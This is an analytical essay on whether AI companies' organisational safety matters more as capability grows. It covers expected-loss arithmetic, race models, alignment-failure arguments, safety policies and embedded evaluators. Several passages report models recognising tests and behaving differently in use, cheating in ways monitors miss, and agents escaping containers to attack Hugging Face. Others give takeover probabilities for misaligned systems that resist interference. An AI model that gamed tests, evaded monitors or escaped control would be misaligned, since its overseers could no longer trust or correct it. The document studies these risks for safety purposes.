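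The company can also search for gaps in the container first, as OpenAI now does with its strongest models. Its testers can fail many times, while an agent's failed escape may set off an alarm, and the company can redesign the environment whenever the testers succeed. But an agent needs only one serious gap that the testers missed, and a model in training may be more capable than the models that tested its container.

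These replies qualify the premise that gaps left by carelessness become more dangerous as capability rises. It holds if the model has a reason to use a gap and the company's own search for gaps has not kept up.

### Tests that models recognise

A company can find out whether a model has such a reason only if its tests are informative. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson warns that the latest models may recognise when someone is testing their alignment, aim for a good score and behave quite differently in use. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, and that more capable models can detect signs of an artificial test and adjust their behaviour.

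Developers can also spoil their tests by accident. A *honeypot* is a fake opportunity to misbehave, such as a password that a model could easily steal. Redwood Research points out that if a company generates its honeypots and some of its training examples in the same way, the model may learn to recognise the honeypots. Choosing the best-behaved model can also spoil a test. If a company trains ten versions of a model and discards the seven that its monitor catches cheating, the remaining three could include one that does not cheat and two that cheat in ways the monitor misses. The monitor would find no cheating in any of the three, and the company might release one that cheats.

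However, a model that recognises tests does not always behave worse outside them. OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they would be judged in a test, a behaviour it calls *metagaming*, obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so those tests made the models look worse than they were. OpenAI also no longer relies on fixed tests alone. It observes models in real use and sends AI agents to search for bad behaviour, and it regards the combination as more convincing than any single method. Each method has limits. The agents, for example, can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

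Tests can still stop a release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. A failed test is generally easier to believe than a passed one, because a model trying to look safe would try to pass. If models become better at recognising tests, companies will probably have to trust good results less while still acting on bad ones.

It is less clear that this makes organisational judgement more valuable. Good judgement needs evidence, and if a company learned nothing from its tests, careful managers would know as little about the model as careless ones. Careful managers could still refuse to proceed without better evidence, or limit what the model can do. The premise is therefore a stronger argument for restraint than for interpreting the results skilfully.

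### A simple model of expected loss

A formula can show how these premises combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for a real company:

expected loss = *T* + *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*.

*T* is the expected loss from technical problems that nobody knows how to solve, even if every step goes to plan. *N* is the number of critical steps, such as building a training environment or setting an agent's permissions. *p* is the chance of a lapse at each step, *r* is the chance that somebody catches a lapse in time, and *H* is the harm if nobody does.

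The premise about harm concerns *H*. AI work increases *N* because it lets a company take many more steps. Overstretched human attention, untrustworthy tests and faster failures all lower *r*. So does a model that searches for gaps, since it may find the lapse before the staff do.

The table compares two invented systems. The chance of a lapse at each step is 0.001 for both, so the people who build the more capable system are no more careless.

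| | Less capable system | More capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Critical steps (*N*) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected lapses (*N* × *p*) | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of catching a lapse (*r*) | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Expected uncaught lapses | 0.01 | 1 |
| Harm from each (*H*) | 1 | 100 |
| Expected loss from lapses | 0.01 | 100 |
| Saving from halving *p* | 0.005 | 50 |

Halving the chance of a lapse halves the loss from lapses in both cases, but the reduction is 10,000 times as large with the more capable system. The greater harm per accident accounts for a factor of 100, and the extra steps and poorer detection account for a factor of ten each. The reduction would therefore be 100 times as large even if each accident did no more harm than before.

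The example supports the third reading of "matters more", that improving an organisation removes more risk than it used to. It does not support the first, that each accident does more harm, because it assumes a larger *H*. It also does not show whether organisational causes make up a larger share of the risk, because that depends on *T*. If *T* is 0.01 for the first system, lapses account for half of its expected loss. If *T* is 900 for the second, they account for a tenth (100 ÷ (900 + 100) = 10%). Halving *p* would still save 50 units, but solving the technical problems would save far more.

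Avoiding mistakes also has no special importance in the formula. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 would halve the number of uncaught lapses and save the same 50 units, as would halving *H* by giving the model fewer permissions. Robinson asks both for redundancy, which raises *r*, and for something closer to perfection the first time, which means a lower *p*. A company should start with whichever is cheaper, and for a technology that nobody fully understands, that may well be redundancy or narrower permissions.

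### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that detection gets worse. If AI checkers instead raised *r* to 0.999 for the more capable system, the expected loss from lapses would fall from 100 to 1. Halving *p* would then save 0.5 units instead of 50, which is still 100 times the saving with the older system. To bring the loss back down to 0.01, the checkers would have to catch 99.999% of lapses. AI could also make fewer mistakes than the engineers it replaces. With *r* still at 0.9, the chance of a lapse would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in ten million to bring the loss down to 0.01.

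These thresholds depend on the invented values of *N* and *H*, and a sceptic could choose smaller ones. If the company kept the more capable system in a closed environment where *H* was 1 and *r* was still 0.99, the loss from its lapses would be only 0.1.

The formula also uses a single average for *p* and another for *r*, which hides the effect of haste. Suppose that the company rushes a tenth of its steps. At those steps the chance of a lapse is 0.0055 and checkers miss 55% of lapses. At the others, the chance is 0.0005 and checkers miss 5%. The averages are still 0.001 and 10%, but the expected loss from lapses for the more capable system rises from 100 to

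10,000 × 100 × (0.1 × 0.0055 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.05) = 325.

Halving *p* everywhere would save about 163 units. Preventing the rush, so that every step had the lower rates, would save 300. A company might therefore reduce its losses more by changing its deadlines than by asking everyone to be more careful.

Finally, the formula adds up the harm from every uncaught lapse, as if the company could have one disaster after another. This is reasonable for many small accidents, but a catastrophe that nobody can reverse happens only once. In that case, the chance that at least one lapse goes uncaught matters more than the number of lapses. That chance is

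1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ᴺ.

For the more capable system in the table, the chance of catastrophe is about 63%, and halving *p* would lower it to 39%. With a harm of 100, this reduces the expected harm by about 24 units instead of 50. If a still more capable system involved 100,000 critical steps and nothing else changed, halving *p* would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 99.995% to 99.3%, reducing the expected harm by about 0.7 units. About five uncaught lapses would still be expected, and one is enough to cause a catastrophe. The value of better organisation would therefore rise with capability at first and then fall. The company could still avoid the catastrophe by reducing the number of steps that could cause one, or by not building the system.

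## Arguments that organisation matters less, or that other things decide

In the formula for expected loss, a better-run company has a lower chance of a lapse at each step (*p*) and a higher chance of catching one in time (*r*). Most people who doubt the scaling claim accept that these chances affect safety. But some expect AI itself to do nearly all the work of catching lapses. Others think that unsolved technical problems, competition or the users of AI affect safety more than a company's own habits do.

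### AI as its own checker

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes the view that safety will "take care of itself" because AI has become better at most kinds of work, and checking is one of them. On this view, safety is a capability like any other, so it should improve as companies put more resources into AI, and customers with important tasks will pay for it.

AI has already found faults that experts missed. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. OpenAI's automated search for graded reasoning also found errors its staff missed.

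If this continues, *r* will rise, and *p* may fall as AI writes more reliable code. But finding a fault is different from showing that there are none. A cryptographer can test an attack that a model describes, but nobody has a similar test for a report that a training run is free of faults, because the run may contain one that the checker does not recognise.

A better checker also improves only part of *r*. Somebody catches a lapse only if the company checks the work in question, the checker spots the lapse, and staff act on the report. If *c*, *d* and *a* are the chances of these three things, then

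*r* = *c* × *d* × *a*.

Suppose a company checks 99% of its work, AI spots 99.9% of the lapses in that work, and staff act on 95% of the reports. Then *r* is about 94%. For the more capable system in the earlier example, whose lapses would cause a loss of 1,000 units if nobody caught any, the expected loss is about 60 units. A perfect checker would reduce it only to 59.5. Staff who acted on 99% of the reports would reduce it to 21.

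The company could also let AI choose what to check and stop the work on its own. This could be a large improvement. OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping the tests in July, and software could have done it in seconds.

However, the company would then have to trust the checker without being able to check it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had this problem with the model that analysed the transcripts. A company can use several models of different origins so that they are less likely to share a fault. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes such an arrangement. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, the AI systems in the scenario monitor one another while teams of testers constantly try to defeat the controls. Even so, the controls start to become inadequate once AI matches the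 best human experts, and regulators pause further progress for years before they start to trust the systems. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about real monitors, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to be very useful and still did not think that checking would work without deliberate effort.

Another difficulty is that markets and other human systems take time to adapt, a point *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* makes while accepting some of the optimistic view. A company could have an excellent checker and not use it where it matters, as OpenAI did with its monitors before the Hugging Face attack.

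### If nobody knows how to align a superhuman system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think no company, however well run, could safely build a superhuman AI with anything like today's methods. They argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version of the argument.

Some researchers see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. They argue that a system that can complete long and difficult projects must keep working towards a result despite obstacles, so in practice it will pursue goals. Training rewards a system's behaviour but does not let developers choose the goals behind it, and they cannot yet read those goals reliably. A superhuman system would therefore probably pursue goals its developers did not intend. It would also have both a reason and the ability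 to stop people from interfering.

On this view, careful testing would not be enough, because a company can practise only on systems too weak to take control. The first real test of its methods comes with the first system strong enough to take control, and a failure could leave nobody to learn from it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon take aggressive action.

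In the formula, this makes *T*, the expected loss from technical problems that nobody can solve, much larger than the loss from lapses. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, it also reduces the benefit of avoiding lapses. Let *t* be the chance of catastrophe even if the company makes no mistakes, and *q* the chance of one caused by lapses. If the two are independent, the total chance is

1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*).

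In the earlier example, halving the chance of a lapse at each step lowered *q* from 63% to 39%. This reduces the total chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points if *t* is 30%, but by only 2.4 points if *t* is 90%, because then a catastrophe would probably happen even at a careful company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on what its developers decide to do, and on how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully a company trains it, how well the company can examine its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

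thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that carelessness can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doubts that the same will be true of superintelligence. Success with current models cannot settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect safeguards to work reasonably well until a system is strong enough to defeat them.

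One reply to them is that companies do not have to go straight from today's models to vastly superhuman ones. They could stop at systems of roughly human ability, which people may still be able to control, and use those to work on alignment. In comments that thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people and AI systems working together would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably to back off, and that people are unlikely to listen. Only the first prediction is about how hard the technical problem is, since the second is about whether organisations can accept bad news.

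The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi also quotes, does not believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. If Lee is right, a misaligned system might do serious damage without being able to take over, and people would get another chance.

### How much willingness to act might change the risk

Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover are personal judgements, but they indicate how much different researchers think human choices could change the outcome. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including a seizure of power by people, at about 50%. These figures are not directly comparable with MIRI's, because MIRI assumes that governments do not take aggressive action, while Greenblatt's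 overall estimates allow for whatever governments may do.

Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2040* with Greenblatt and four others, gives separate estimates for different responses to the danger. The table shows these estimates as Hamamoto reports them. The second column is the time from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that could take over.

| Response | Time | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
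|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% |
| The leading company uses some of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation and export controls buy time | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| The United States sabotages China's AI projects and uses the longer lead for safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Countries agree to a slowdown that they can verify | About 6 years | 72% |

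Lifland estimates that the leading company could reduce the chance of a takeover from 75% to 60% by using some of its lead for safety, although this would add only about a month to the time available. That is a large effect for one company, but a verified slowdown, which no company could achieve alone, would reduce the chance to 28%.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. He is confident only that the verified slowdown is substantially better than racing, sabotage or a company acting alone. He also helped write the plan that scores highest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of good organisation, because a slowdown would also give researchers six years to find better methods, which could reduce *T* even if companies remained just as careless.

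The authors agree on the verified slowdown, but their estimates of the chance that governments will adopt it range from 3% to 15%. Their estimates for the race range from 25% to 50%. Even under the slowdown, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### A race between developers

A company that knows how to be careful may still decide not to be, because it fears losing to competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster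 otherwise.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model draws each team's skill at random from between 0 and the remaining variable, *µ*. A high *µ* therefore means that differences in skill matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners, not that the AI is more capable.

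Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε* multiplied by its 1/*n* chance of winning. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

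*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

In the model, every team chooses complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*, where *µ* is the largest possible difference in skill between teams, *e* is how hostile the teams are to each other, and *n* is the number of teams. With five teams that are as hostile as the model allows, the largest difference in skill would have to be worth at least five times as much as abandoning all precautions. If it is worth less, the teams accept some risk of disaster.

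The table gives the risk for several cases, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
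| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

In the model, the race is always safer when there is less enmity between teams, and when skill counts for more in deciding who wins. Having more teams usually makes it more dangerous. Information about skill also adds to the risk, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Companies that publish impressive test results may therefore be speeding one another up. But the model does not cover information about rivals' precautions, which might let a company see that it does not need to cut its own.

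The model also implies that the effect of one company's unusually good culture depends on how much speed the company gives up for safety. When five hostile teams compete and *µ* is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.2. If one team insists on complete safety instead, its chance of winning falls from 20% to less than 0.01%, so its caution has almost no effect on the outcome. If *µ* is 3, the others choose a safety level of 0.6 and the careful team still has a chance of about 10%.

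Competition changes *p* and *r* in the formula for expected loss, because rushed staff make more mistakes and catch fewer. In the race model, whether there is a disaster depends on the winner's precautions, so the dependence claim is true. But a team in the model cannot freely choose to be careful and still expect to win.

In the model, only one team can win, each team makes a single choice of safety level, and precautions never help a team win. Real companies can sell a reliable product or lose customers after an accident, and several can succeed at once. The model also doesn't show whether competition will become more dangerous as AI improves. That would happen if automated research let companies gain much more by skipping checks, but nobody has measured *µ* for the AI industry.

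### Safety policies that depend on competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six out of 13 AI companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk compared with that of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though the wording for Microsoft and Amazon was vague. These were the policies as of October 2025, and some have since changed.

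Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, the company broadened the exception to say it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, on the condition that it rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

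Strict safeguards on one model may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get help from another, but Williams and colleagues show that this reasoning assumes the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing useful by combining the two. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, because a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice does more damage as more people use it. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

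A company also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, although it may struggle to assess even its own. Small increases in risk also compound. If five companies in turn each accepted a 10% increase in the total risk, it would end up 61% higher. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

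These clauses give limited support to the view that competition decides how careful companies are. They show that companies wanted the option to follow a less careful rival, but Williams and colleagues do not report any company using it.

### The proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

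The heads of the companies followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk expressed support within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that the four biggest companies rarely agree. Amodei wanted leading companies to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he also hoped for agreements with authoritarian governments, and that the most ambitious agreement would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

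By the end of November the proposals had become more specific. Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But the companies had signed only a voluntary accord, and Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

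The race model predicts such requests, because a team that wants to be careful benefits if the others have to be careful too. But there are less flattering explanations. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $2 trillion, and that its reputation for safety is part of what it would be selling. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups could not. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety.

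The companies' conduct suggests that competition limits their choices but does not fully determine them. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, all in a very competitive market and without a binding agreement. But these delays were short, and they do not show that a company would accept a year's delay while its rivals carried on.

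Governments also compete. When reporters asked Trump about the danger, he dismissed the warnings and added that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the race model, a government that holds this view has high enmity, and agreements between companies in one country would not remove that enmity.

### When many organisations have the technology

The organisations that build AI may also matter less than those that use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model, broadened this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world greatly but over decades, roughly as electricity did. Invention can be fast, but businesses and public bodies have to reorganise their work before they can make much use of it. That delay gives people time to decide what to hand over to AI and to build defences. In their view, safety depends largely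 on how hospitals, banks and governments use the technology, and on how well society can withstand its failures.

Models that anyone can download strengthen the argument. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied or stop them from removing its safeguards. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* notes that such models encourage innovation and prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but need strong defences against misuse. Sacks also points to the many small custom models that businesses now use.

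If downloadable models reach a given level of capability a year after the leading companies' models do, those companies' care protects the public from misuse of that capability for about a year. Unless hospitals and software firms spend that year preparing, this care only delays the damage.

In the formula, strong defences reduce *H*, the harm from a lapse that nobody catches. Users also have their own steps, with their own chances of making and catching mistakes. If 1,000 organisations use the same model and each has a 2% chance of setting it up dangerously, we should expect 20 dangerous systems. If the developer instead has a 2% chance of leaving a serious fault in the model that affects every user, the expected number is also 20, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 1,000 at once. Society can probably cope with 20 separate failures more easily than with 1,000 simultaneous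 ones, so the developer has a special responsibility even when its users are just as likely to make a mistake.

The expectation of slow adoption may also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that a company which adopts computers needs specialists and new software, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do this work itself and train the staff to use it. It gives regulation as the main reason to expect a longer delay. Regulation may well slow hospitals and banks, but it would do less to slow a software company that can start using a new agent the next day.

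AI companies are the first users of their own models, so they do not have to wait for adoption. Slow adoption elsewhere did not protect Hugging Face from the agents in OpenAI's tests. The argument that users matter most therefore applies better to ordinary accidents and misuse than to accidents inside the companies that build the most capable systems.

### Which positions reject the scaling claim

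Only the arguments about AI checkers and about alignment could refute the scaling claim, and each needs a strong assumption. If AI could choose what to check, stop dangerous work and deserve people's trust, a careless company might become almost as safe as a careful one. The evidence from 2026 shows that AI can find faults people miss, but not that a company can safely let it make the final decision. As long as people make that decision, organisation still matters, although it depends on fewer people.

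If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, good management at a company determined to build a superhuman system would matter more for a while as capability rises and then hardly at all, because even the best-run company would fail. But somebody still has to decide whether to build the system. Soares thinks an especially competent and lucky humanity might heed the warning signs and stop, which makes the competence of governments more important as capability rises.

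People who argue from competition accept that careful work reduces risk and may reduce it more as AI improves, but they deny that one company can do enough of it without losing to the others. If they are right, the organisations that matter most would be those able to make and enforce an agreement between rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor place more of the responsibility on the users of AI and the people who defend against its misuse. A more capable agent can do more damage when a hospital gives it too much access, so the hospital's own habits would matter more too.

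## Whether a safer organisation can be built, inspected or required

Knowing that an organisation affects safety is useful only if somebody can improve the organisation. Managers can try to change how their staff work, and inspectors or lawmakers can put pressure on a company from outside. Hospitals and factories have tried to change their cultures for decades, but AI companies have much less experience. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed only in the autumn of 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside them for weeks or months.

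### Changing a culture on purpose

*Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy* (2013), by Sallie Weaver and colleagues, reviewed 33 studies of attempts to improve safety culture in hospitals. In 20 of the studies, hospitals trained staff in teamwork or communication. In others, executives walked round the wards and talked to staff, or hospitals combined several measures in one unit. Twenty-nine studies found some improvement in culture or in patients' health, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Most of the studies only compared hospitals before and after the change, so they could not show whether the hospitals would have improved anyway.

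Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short list of hygiene steps for inserting catheters, had staff stop the procedure if a doctor skipped one, and ran a programme to improve their safety culture. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that a dangerous kind of bloodstream infection had fallen by up to 66%. When English hospitals copied the approach, their infections fell sharply too, but infections were also falling in units that had not yet started the programme. The programme may have helped, but something else probably did too.

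Dov Zohar's *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002) describes an experiment with a control group. Zohar asked workers how often their supervisors talked to them about safety, and gave some of the supervisors and their managers the results every week. Those supervisors began to talk about safety more, while the others did not change. In the groups whose supervisors received the results, minor injuries fell, more people wore earplugs, and safety climate scores rose.

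Zohar's experiment changed what supervisors were held accountable for, which fits Andrew Hopkins' view that an organisation's structure creates its culture. An AI company could try something similar by telling research managers each week how often their teams had heard them put safety ahead of a deadline. But the experiment measured minor injuries, and preventing those may do little to prevent a disaster.

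### Why AI companies are a hard case

David Manheim, who has written about building a safety culture for AI, thinks the methods of other industries will not transfer easily. A safety culture usually needs people to agree about the dangers, and AI researchers disagree about them. People also take more care when they see the danger often or could be hurt themselves. A pilot who makes a mistake may die with the passengers, whereas most harm from AI is rare, lies in the future, or falls on people outside the company. For example, the engineers whose agents broke into Hugging Face were in no physical danger.

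Airlines and hospitals reinforce their safety cultures with routines such as checklists and drills. Manheim doubts this will work for AI, because few of AI's worst risks come up in daily work. AI companies also took their habits from universities, where few people expect their research to hurt anyone, and from start-ups, which value speed. The companies do not hire for an interest in safety culture, and a culture is hard to change once it is established.

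Some of these obstacles look smaller after 2026. Staff at several companies have now seen their own models attack real organisations, so the danger is less abstract. Routine checks can also catch some errors. Reading a sample of training episodes every week, as routinely as a pilot runs through a checklist, could have exposed the larger grading error at Anthropic. But Manheim's point about outsiders still holds, and people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to stop a particular test.

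Manheim suggests that organisations look for risks in advance, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and commission audits. He warns that audits are most useful where people already care about safety. Elsewhere, organisations can treat them as a formality or cheat on them, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. But an audit can at least make a company's carelessness widely known.

### Controls inside a company

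A company can give somebody the authority to stop work before its culture improves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 AI companies. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

Such a rule means an engineer doesn't have to win an argument the night before a launch, but the company can rewrite the rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level in its safety policy by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in 2025, when its policy contained only part of the promised definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

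The policy has since changed again. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, complains that the third version abandons Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Both men may be right, since a company can act carefully this year and still have removed a promise that would have constrained it next year.

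Reporting near misses is another control, but the number of reports is easy to misread. Suppose a company has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 20% of them. The next year it has 60, but staff trust the system more and report half. Reports have risen from 20 to 30 although near misses have fallen by 40%, so a manager with a target for fewer reports would be punishing an improvement. In American aviation, NASA collects reports on behalf of the regulator and removes the names, so people have less to fear from admitting mistakes.

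Staff at OpenAI may now be afraid to speak up. The three safety researchers it fired in October told its leaders that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to KJZZ. Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them, staff who do not know the reason may decide it is safer to say nothing.

Internal auditors check whether the other controls work. At OpenAI, they could pick 50 serious alerts at random and see whether staff had dismissed each one or paused the work within 30 minutes. But auditors who check only whether people follow the rules can miss a gap in the rules. Before July 2026, such auditors might have found that the monitors worked well wherever OpenAI used them, without asking why it did not use them on its cybersecurity tests.

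Safety staff can also report to someone other than the managers whose products they may delay, but they still need resources and information. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work on controlling very capable AI, and promised a fifth of its computing power for safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Leike later claimed that the company had not kept this promise, and Altman reaffirmed it in 2024. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's wider research. This might bring safety researchers closer to the models they worry about, but it also makes it easier for managers with deadlines to reassign them.

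### Evaluators with desks in the building

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work within an AI company. Anthropic committed to such a scheme in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

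When they negotiated the details, however, both companies at first wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They still did as late as 5 October, according to people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

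Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. The table compares METR's terms with those of Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November. The details for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, those for Apollo Research from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and those for Transluce from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

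| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
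| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm anything that rests only on talks with staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI also gave METR the job of looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which is narrower than METR's job at Anthropic. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

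These assessments could still find important faults. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems discovered several new weaknesses. But OpenAI's trouble in the early summer of 2026 was partly that warnings did not reach the people who needed them. Someone who examines only models and training records is unlikely to notice that, and it would be easier to see in messages between staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read staff messages on its internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

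Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger would probably not want those managers to know about the conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

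thezvi welcomes the assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's task at Anthropic comes closer to this, because it can publish findings about the company's practices that Anthropic may not veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports, needs approval to publish.

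### Who chooses and pays the inspectors

Both companies select their own evaluators, a practice that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises in OpenAI's scheme. An evaluator who is too harsh may not be invited back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it could still lose future invitations.

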